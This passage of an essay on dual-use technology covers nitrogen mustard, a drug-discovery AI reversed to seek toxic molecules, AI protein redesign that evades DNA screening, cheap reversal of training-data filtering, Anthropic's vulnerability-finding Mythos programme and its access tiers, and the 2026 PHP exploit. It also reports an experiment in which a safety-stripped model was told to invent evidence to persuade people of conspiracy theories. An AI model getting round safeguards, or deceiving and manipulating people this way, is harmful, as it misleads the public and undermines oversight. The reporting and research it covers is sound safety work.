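Gas reaches whoever is downwind, in an amount nobody controls. A doctor measures the dose, injects it into someone whose disease justifies the risk, and then counts the patient's blood cells. If the count falls too far, she waits to give more until the surviving marrow cells have multiplied and replaced those that were lost. Surviving tumour cells can also multiply, which is one reason the early remissions were short.

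Nitrogen mustard fits the neutrality thesis well, and better than nuclear explosives did. Plowshare's engineers wanted the force of the explosion but spent years trying to get rid of the radioactivity, whereas Goodman and Gilman wanted the same effect that the Krumbhaars had found in dead soldiers. They changed the dose, the target and the supervision without changing the chemistry.

Nitrogen mustard doesn't distinguish a lymphoma cell from a healthy marrow cell. Doctors could use the molecule unaltered only because treatment in a hospital let them target the cancer indirectly, through dose and timing. Chemists later altered the molecule too. *Serendipity in Neuro-Oncology* traces one descendant, the brain tumour drug lomustine, to the search for other drugs that attack DNA as nitrogen mustard does. Nitrogen mustards are still among the most widely used chemotherapy drugs, according to *Yale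 Alumni Magazine*.

### A drug search with one preference reversed

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and they later wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

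One part of their software proposed new molecules, and the other predicted how strongly each would act on a disease and how toxic it would be. The software's objective was a score that combined these predictions, rising with useful activity and falling with toxicity. The first part learned to propose molecules that scored well. For the conference, the researchers changed the score so that toxicity raised it too.

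In less than six hours the software listed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, which suggests that the reversed search worked as intended. The software predicted that many of the others would be more toxic than any publicly known weapon. Fabio Urbina, who ran the experiment with the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". He and Ekins felt uncomfortable with the result and stopped without narrowing down the list or testing anything on it.

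Nobody made any of the molecules, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out. The result was a list of predictions, and predictions about rare things are often wrong even when the method is good. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers, cites a method that averaged 87 per cent accuracy across nine toxicity tests, counting toxic and harmless chemicals equally. Suppose that a method is right 87 per cent of the time about both kinds, and that 100 of 10,000 candidates are really very toxic. It flags 87 of those, but it also flags 13 per cent of the 9,900 others:

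87 ÷ (87 + 1,287) ≈ 6%

Only about one flagged molecule in sixteen would match the method's prediction. These proportions are invented, and the company's software may have done better or worse. A search that rewards high scores has a further weakness, because it also finds molecules whose toxicity the predictor overestimates. The same happens in ordinary drug discovery, where many molecules that score well on a computer fail in the laboratory.

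To turn a poisonous molecule into a weapon, somebody also has to make it, keep it stable and deliver it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought that regulating the software would be premature until someone showed that it could readily help to produce weapons. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied in effect that a fast supply of candidates could still speed up the work.

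Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was right about what the experiment had shown. But her argument depends on practical skill remaining scarce, and the OPCW advisers expect automation to make it less scarce. Laboratories that run experiments by remote control, with software choosing the next step, are still mostly in advanced research, but companies have begun to sell the parts. The advisers therefore want the OPCW to watch these laboratories and keep a current list of firms that sell AI tools for planning how to make chemicals.

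The researchers had doubts about publishing. They withheld details of their method, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. In his slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins asked whether the work should have happened at all. The work did bring him invitations from the White House, the OPCW and many others who might do something about the problem. Still, readers could understand the central idea without the missing details, and no editor could withdraw it. It is therefore more useful to control access to the models and the companies that turn a design into a substance.

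Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors proposed letting outsiders use such models only through an interface on the owner's computers, so that the owner could set the objective and refuse suspicious requests. They also wanted a hotline for reporting anyone designing poisons. The OPCW advisers suggest checking customers' identities and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. All of these measures restrict who can use the model's abilities without changing them, much as Plowshare left the explosive in the government's hands.

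### Using protein design to repair DNA screening

The researchers had also warned that companies that make chemicals to order do few checks. DNA manufacturers do more. Scientists who want to produce a protein usually start by ordering the DNA that encodes it, and many suppliers compare each order with sequences from known toxins and dangerous microbes. If they find a close match, an employee reviews the order and the customer.

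AI protein design creates a gap in this system. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and proteins with different sequences can have similar shapes. A design model can therefore propose a version of a harmful protein that a search for similar sequences may miss.

In 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published a test of this gap in the journal Science. They used design models to rewrite harmful proteins on a computer and checked whether several screening programs would detect the rewritten versions. The programs missed many of them. The team told the programs' makers before publishing, and several updated their software, which then caught most but not all of the sequences missed earlier. The researchers made none of the proteins, so the test did not show how many would have worked. They also put the most sensitive details under controlled access.

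Microsoft's team found the gap only because their model could disguise a harmful protein. People who use AI to find weaknesses in software likewise need a model that can do what an attacker would do. The repair helps only where suppliers screen their orders with the updated programs, and somebody with the same design models can look for whatever those programs still miss.

### Leaving the hazardous data out

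Developers have also tried to change what a model can do, instead of controlling who uses it. This became more urgent in 2025, when several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Safeguards added in post-training are weak if anyone can download the model and train it further. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse "unlearning", in which developers try to remove knowledge a model already has.

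The alternative is to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that first searches training documents for a list of terms related to biological threats. A document with at least two of them goes to a small language model, which judges whether the content is hazardous. In the strictest version, they skipped the second step and dropped every document the list had flagged, about 8 per cent of the total. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

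They then trained several language models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did as well as the others on general tests but badly on questions about biology related to weapons. (The questions are harmless and stand in for knowledge that people don't want to publish.) The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred rounds of training, or fewer. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 rounds and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

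Filtering removes some hazardous knowledge from a model, but the model can still use such information if somebody supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

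Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attack of ten thousand rounds would cost less than $100 in computing time, provided the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

Maiwald and his colleagues ran their own experiments on specialised models, which learn from protein sequences as a language model learns from text. Developers of some well-known biology models already leave out data on viruses as a precaution. To find out how much this achieves and how long the effect lasts, Maiwald's team trained models of five sizes, some on all the proteins in a large database and others without the viral ones. The largest had about 400 times as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as the smallest.

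The filtering was fairly selective. The filtered and unfiltered models did almost equally well on non-viral proteins, but the filtered models did worse on viral ones, and that gap widened with model size. In one test, the models predicted how a mutation would affect a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models' predictions for viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with experiments. The filtered models improved by 0.071, or 36 per cent as much. On other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered models. This is encouraging because larger models are more worrying. However, the loss was uneven. At the largest size, most of it came from a single family of viruses, and there was hardly any for some other families.

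The effect of filtering also didn't last. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the sequences they had left out, performance on viral proteins recovered almost completely, with a small loss elsewhere. Larger models cost more to retrain, but none needed more than about $80 of computing time. An attacker would also need the missing data. Filtering a model that anyone can download therefore makes misuse less convenient and stops people who lack the data or the skill to retrain it. Filtering is more useful when a developer keeps the model on its own computers, because it can prevent retraining, although users may still supply the missing facts themselves.

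Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users. Predicting how a virus will mutate helps people design vaccines, and a model that has never seen a viral protein is a worse tool for this. Some researchers are trying to avoid this trade-off by confining the hazardous knowledge to one part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

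### From milligrams to tonnes

Goodman and Gilman kept all of the weapon's action on the body, but to treat patients they had to add injection, measured doses, blood counts and a reason to accept the risk. Urbina and Ekins reused all of their drug-discovery software and had to add almost nothing, because a program that can recognise poisons well enough to avoid them already has most of what it needs to look for them. Only the attempts to filter training data changed what the technique itself could do.

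Nitrogen mustard continued to damage bone marrow and endanger the people handling it after it became a medicine. The drug still injures tissue if it leaks from a vein. Because it works by damaging DNA, it can also cause a new cancer years after treating the first. The drug-design software was just as fast and made the same kinds of errors after its objective was reversed.

Nitrogen mustard can become a weapon again without any chemical change. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a country to keep it for medical use, but the country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals on the treaty's list. Hospitals use the drug in milligrams, so anyone who wanted a weapon would need a factory, which inspectors have some chance of finding.

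A weapons programme needs tonnes more nitrogen mustard than a hospital does, but it can use the same copy of the drug-design software. The software's owner can switch it from avoiding toxic molecules to seeking them in an afternoon, and switch it back just as quickly. Diluted uranium has to go through an enrichment plant before it can be used in a bomb, whereas restoring what filtering had removed from the largest filtered protein model took only the missing data and about $80.

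## AI that finds software vulnerabilities, used for defence

Urbina and Ekins had to reverse their software's scoring to make it search for poisons. A model that searches for faults in computer programs doesn't need even that change, because attackers and defenders look for the same faults.

A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone make a program do something its owner never allowed, such as reveal passwords or obey a stranger's commands. An exploit is a way of using the fault, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the fault. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to an unreleased language model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic tried to keep the model's use defensive by choosing who could use it, without changing what it could do.

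### From reading code to a patch or an exploit

Suppose a program sets aside room for a list of twenty entries, but a message from outside can contain twenty-one. The last entry overwrites whatever the computer stored next to the list. Somebody has to notice both the limit of twenty in one file and the missing check on incoming messages, perhaps in another, to suspect this. Many scanning tools only look for known patterns of bad code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the company's scanner follows data through the program and works out how the parts interact, much as a human researcher would.

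The next step is to confirm the suspicion. The researcher or the model sends an overlong message to a test copy of the program and checks whether it crashes. They also have to find out whether an outsider can reach that part of the code and how much harm an attack could do. A fault that only crashes a program is usually less serious than one that lets an attacker control the computer.

Attackers and defenders do the same work until they confirm that a flaw is real. The defender then reports it, someone writes a patch and checks that it breaks nothing else, and everyone who uses the program has to install the patch. The attacker has to turn a crash in a test into an exploit that works reliably on other people's machines.

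Defensive work can also involve building attacks, because a working exploit is the most convincing proof that a flaw is serious. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an exploit that Mythos Preview built for wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificate that makes a fake bank website look genuine. The library's developers have since patched the flaw.

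A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then target anyone who has not yet installed the patch. The Atlantic Council cites a report by Anthropic's security team that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

### A skill that general models share

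Finding flaws doesn't seem to require a model built for security work. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mythos Preview was also useful for a quite different job at one bank, where it helped staff detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after somebody had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This suggests that skill at finding flaws comes largely from a general ability to read code and reason about it, which also makes such models useful for research.

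Developers may not be able to easily remove a language model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Developers of protein models could leave viral sequences out of the training data and still model other proteins well. But a programmer has to know how programs fail in order to write reliable ones, so a language model without that knowledge would probably be a worse programmer.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities better than other models did. The UK's AI Security Institute provided some independent evidence against this when it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-step simulated attacks. If Schneier is right, Anthropic achieves little by restricting the model, because people can get the same results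 from another.

### Choosing who may use it

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The first users included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The project had about 50 users at first, and in June the company added 150 more, some in power, water and healthcare (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*).

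The company reasoned that no AI developer, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also expected other developers to have equally capable models soon. The project was meant to make use of the time before then, starting with organisations whose software many others depend on.

This gave Anthropic an unusual kind of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also depend on AI companies for access to the best models. A small water company outside the project faces the same attackers as one inside it. Starting with widely used software is a sensible way to protect both, but it doesn't protect software that only the small company uses.

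Anthropic also set rules for disclosing the flaws Claude finds. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, and give them 90 days before making it public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this period for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days for the most serious flaws, 45 for the rest, and seven for any that attackers are already using, with short extensions if they are making progress. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details.

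A shorter deadline leaves less time for somebody else to find the same flaw, but if a volunteer can't meet it, the flaw may become public before a patch is ready. The policy partly allows for this with a promise to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports.

While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes only a hash of the report, a string of characters calculated from its text. Nobody can work out the report from the hash. When the company later publishes the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The inspections of Russian uranium likewise allowed checks without giving away secrets.

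Another approach is to offer the results without access to the model. In August, Anthropic put a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, inside its code scanner. According to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, this gives customers the model's abilities without making the model available to people who might misuse it. According to TNW (2026), a person has to approve every patch, and the scan gives no other access to the model. This prevents a lot of misuse, because a customer can't ask the scanner to attack a network. But attackers can also use a list of real flaws, so the arrangement is safest when customers scan only their own code.

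### Three levels of permission

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of special access, which replaced a single level on 6 October. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and confirming that a flaw is real, and individuals can apply for it with proof of identity. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Specialized Access is for the few organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

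The controls become stricter at the higher levels. A red team needs background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and at most 75 people may use its access. The limit for Specialized Access is 25. Uses forbidden to everyone include extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps records of what users do, and it can withdraw their access at any time.

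A test described in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) shows how much these permissions matter. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 fifty security tasks. For a user with no special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

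The safeguards therefore separate defensive from offensive work, at least on this test. They recognise offensive requests and refuse them, but the model keeps the ability to carry them out. An approved red team gets all of that ability because its job requires it, but anyone who took over one of the team's accounts would get it too. This is why so many of the rules are about passwords, devices and staff.

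### How many flaws have been fixed

Anthropic itself searched for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, including projects that much of the internet relies on. It hired six outside security firms to check what the model found. A firm reproduces each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers asked to receive findings without this check.

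Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the totals for 2 November. A message on Openwall (2026) preserves the main figures for 22 May, and Anthropic's May update has the rest.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
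| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The improvement in the share is also a little uncertain, because Anthropic removed many duplicate reports before the November count, which reduced the total and so raised the share (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

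In May, Anthropic could fairly say that most maintainers were still within their 90 days, but that no longer explains why older reports have no known patch. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about three fifths of those reports would still have no known patch more than five months later, although some may have been duplicates. Another explanation from May, that maintainers were overloaded, still applies. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

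Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts far fewer repairs, using Anthropic's ledger of individual findings instead of the dashboard totals. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger had 7,349 entries in November. Garrity counted 5,276 flaws after leaving out 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The ledger marked 217 of them as fixed, which is about 4 per cent of his count and 0.6 per cent of all the possible flaws the models had flagged.

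The two counts measure slightly different things. The dashboard includes any patch that appeared after a report, even if the maintainers never replied, and Anthropic sometimes has to search for such patches itself. The ledger may also be out of date, since the company updates it in large batches. But the gap has been growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421. By November the dashboard's total had risen by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. Until Anthropic explains the growing gap, outsiders can trace 217 fixes to individual entries but must rely on the company for the total of 629.

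In October Anthropic announced that the project's partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. These are in addition to the flaws from its own open-source scanning, of which it had verified about 5,500 by then. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times greater. "Verified" means that somebody confirmed the flaw, whether or not anybody fixed it. Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic withholds most details of its partners' findings to protect their users. Schneier had already complained in May that the company was asking people to trust it.

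### What the reports cost their readers

Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. On 6 November he wrote that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. In an earlier batch of five, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

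This looks very different from Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings were real. But that rate covers only findings that the outside firms had examined, not the 3,225 reports sent unchecked, which may include some of Stenberg's. It also counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Stenberg's sample is small and comes from a single project. Still, maintainers have to read every report to find the useful ones, and the Atlantic Council notes that security reports to cURL had already doubled in a year.

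Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Among those the ledger showed in September as rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Claude's ratings therefore do little to help a busy maintainer decide what to read first, because nearly all of them are high or critical.

On 8 October, a month before Stenberg's post, Anthropic acknowledged that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It also launched a scanner that open-source maintainers can run on their own projects, reviewing the results themselves. Some maintainers may welcome this, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reviewing. Garrity complains that the work is moving to the volunteers whom the project promised to help.

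Money may help with some of this. Anthropic donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, and in August it added $35 million in credits for its models. Credits can pay for automated scanning and drafting patches, but the shortage is of maintainers' time, and credits can't directly pay a maintainer's salary.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The clearest example of a defensive finding that became an attacker's lead came from outside Project Glasswing. It concerned PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of the websites whose language is known.

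In early August, researchers at the security firm Calif found two critical flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server. They used AI tools through an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, along with considerable expertise of their own. Some of the underlying weaknesses had been known since 2024 but were judged too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. A researcher at Wiz, another security company, told WIRED that no human attacker could have used the bug.

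This is an unusually clear example of Morrow's argument about options becoming easier to use. Specialists already knew about the weakness, and AI tools made it easier to use, both for the people who wanted it repaired and for anyone else with similar tools.

The researchers privately told PHP's developers, who prepared a patch for release on 22 October. The developers gave it early to companies that distribute PHP, so that users everywhere could update at the same time. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises the PHP Foundation's account of what went wrong.

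On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to spread online. One source was a self-employed consultant who posted them on a technology forum as a warning. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that he apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. The post gave no technical details, but it revealed that PHP had two very serious flaws. In response, the developers brought the release forward by a day.

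That evening, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies were already circulating. The next morning Chainguard, one of the companies with early access, released patched versions of PHP more than six hours before the agreed time. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the patch while most users still couldn't get it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he acted because he believed attackers were already trying to use the flaws. 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, citing Politico, reports that others involved disputed his evidence, and that he called the decision a grey area. He had some reason for concern. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, Amazon later disclosed that one of its honeypots (decoy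 servers that record attacks) had caught an attempt on 17 October. More attempts followed in the early hours of 21 October, before Chainguard's release.

Nobody has established how the first attacker knew about the flaws. Somebody may have leaked the information earlier, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently, as both OpenAI and Wiz had done after Calif. If the attacker did find them independently, even perfect secrecy among the defenders would not have prevented it.

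Attacks increased quickly once the patch was public. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Governments took websites, including 32 services in Britain, offline while they updated them. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site that carried its own advice, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

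Early warning did help some defenders. Cloudflare had protections running about nine hours before the official disclosure, including for non-paying customers. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the first attempt confirmed to have succeeded was against a researcher's honeypot. Three weeks after the patch, a consultant interviewed by ITPro knew of only a handful of attempts that had led to real break-ins, though he said others might come to light.

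But the known break-ins were serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on Check Point security equipment that began on 30 October, in which intruders installed backdoors and, in some cases, destructive software. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers also broke into a network affiliated with the US government. By then the patch had been available for weeks, but more than half of the 50 million exposed servers still didn't have it.

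Many of their owners had no easy way to get it. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported. The Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.

### Whether defenders come out ahead

Attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers publish. By late September, Garrity had traced 300 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic or its project, and attackers were known to have used two of them. One of the two, a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for running websites, also appears on Anthropic's dashboard.

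This figure is reassuring about the average flaw, though it may rise because some of the 300 were recent and attackers don't announce their successes. It is a poor guide to total harm, since flaws differ enormously in the damage they can do. The two in PHP caused more disruption than most sets of several hundred flaws would. If defenders could tell in advance which two of every 300 would matter, they could fix those at once and leave the rest. But that requires judging severity, which the model does badly and which takes up the maintainers' time.

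A low rate of attack also weakens the case for finding so many flaws. If nobody was going to use most of them, repairing those prevents little harm, and the reports delay work on the few that matter. A counterargument is that attackers ignored most flaws partly because building an exploit took a skilled person a long time. Now that an exploit costs $2,000 and takes a few hours, they can afford to be less selective, so the past rate of attack may underestimate the future rate.

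Anthropic hopes the danger is temporary. Defenders can use these models to check code before releasing it, and the stock of old, easily found flaws should eventually run down. A security expert quoted by WIRED also thought the supply of such flaws was limited. This argument has some merit, but new code brings new flaws, and a hasty patch can introduce one. On 19 November, four weeks after the emergency, PHP's developers patched 18 more vulnerabilities. A security company had used AI to find at least one of the critical ones.

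The results so far depend mostly on who has to make the repairs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's scanner with an ordinary public model patched over 2,100 in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their working on their own code. In these cases the organisation that found the flaws also had the staff and authority to fix them. PHP's flaws had to pass from researchers to a tiny foundation, then to distributors, and then to the owners of millions of servers, some of whom had not updated anything in years. AI made finding the flaws much faster, but updating the servers remained about as slow as before. Defenders of that kind of software are probably worse off for now, and will remain so until somebody pays for the repairs or makes updates automatic.

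### Patches that stay in place

Project Glasswing kept every capability of the model that an attacker would want, including the ability to build exploits. Anthropic added safeguards to the restricted versions to block some requests, but it changed the model far less than the rules around it: who could use it, how long a finding stayed secret and who had to approve a patch. The neutrality thesis therefore describes the search for flaws quite well, since the work is the same until somebody decides what to do with the result.

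It describes the consequences less well. Every finding remained useful to attackers until users had installed the patch, whatever the finder's intentions. The model also produced suspected vulnerabilities faster than people could check them. This is easier for an attacker to handle than for a maintainer, because an attacker needs only one lead that works and can discard any that look difficult, while a maintainer has to consider them all.

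Switching the model from defence back to attack takes no new training or equipment, only an account with the right permission or another developer's model with similar skills. Anthropic can close an account, but it can't take back what the user has already learned. A repair lasts longer, because once a server's owner has installed a sound patch, no attacker can use that flaw on that server, even with a better model.

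## Persuasive chatbots used to correct false beliefs

People who give up a false belief can take it up again. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking with a chatbot for about eight minutes made people much less sure of conspiracy theories they believed, and that they were still less sure two months later.

Warnings about persuasive AI are mostly about propaganda, but researchers have also used its ability to persuade to correct false beliefs. If that ability is neutral, it should work just as well for someone who wants to spread those beliefs. Researchers have since tested this prediction directly.

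### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists commonly thought that conspiracy theories meet a need, perhaps for certainty or control, and that evidence would therefore hardly affect believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that the evidence had been too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons. A language model can respond to the reasons a particular person gives.

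American adults took part in two experiments. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence. The participant rated this sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only people who gave it at least 50 continued. The model then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

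In the original analysis, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27 per cent of the people whose theory the model had disputed rated that theory below 50, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Ten days and two months later, the treatment group's average belief had not changed significantly. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and the rest misleading.

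These figures need some caution because *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports. A summary by Phelan for the journal's publisher explains that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the authors posted corrected files under the title *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20 per cent and stays down for two months. The result has held up in new experiments, including the one in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, though the original authors took part in much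 of this work.

### What the conversation needs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why the method works by changing one feature at a time. Their first experiment, with 1,290 believers, included these versions:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
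| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the original. In it, the AI still told people their theory was false but relied on stories and appeals to feeling. In a second experiment, a single message written for the participant reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about something else, so most of the effect doesn't require a dialogue.

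The comparisons in the table could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, which is more than half the effect. Knowing that the AI wants to change your mind could therefore weaken the effect somewhat without the experiment showing it. Still, who presents the argument seems to matter less than the argument itself. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports that result from an experiment with 955 people. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still large among people with little trust in it.

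If chatbots persuade mainly through facts, they should be better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. There are usually more good facts against a false theory than for it, so a model arguing for the theory should run short of them.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 on the same scale of 0 to 100. The researchers then told a model to argue that the theory was true or that it was false, chosen at random. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs, so starting with people in the middle made the comparison fair. An automated fact-check rated 91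 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The researchers allowed it to invent evidence whether it was arguing for or against the theory. Participants' belief in the theory averaged 55 at the start. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The difference in size between the two changes could be due to chance.

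The averages don't show how differently people changed in the two conditions. When the model argued against the theory, 16 per cent of participants moved 40 points or more in the direction it argued, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

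Part of this may come from the scale. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and because the average was 55, more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise. The same pattern appeared in the fourth experiment, which used other models, so it probably isn't an accident of one sample. But it is weaker evidence that truth has an advantage than it seems from the two percentages.

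Participants didn't seem to resent the model that misled them. In the first two experiments they thought it offered stronger arguments and more new information than the model that argued against the theory, and they found it less adversarial. This makes sense, since they had picked theories they half believed and the misleading model was agreeing with them. In the first experiment their trust in AI rose more as well. (A pooled analysis of all four experiments in the same paper reports better ratings for the corrective model, so the finding is unsettled.)

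### Undoing the damage

The researchers could not ethically leave people with false beliefs they had just planted, so they told everyone whose model had argued for a theory that it might have lied. These participants then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to almost six points below its level before the misleading conversation. In the second, one participant's belief that the government controls behaviour with aircraft trails rose from 49 to 99 after the misleading conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

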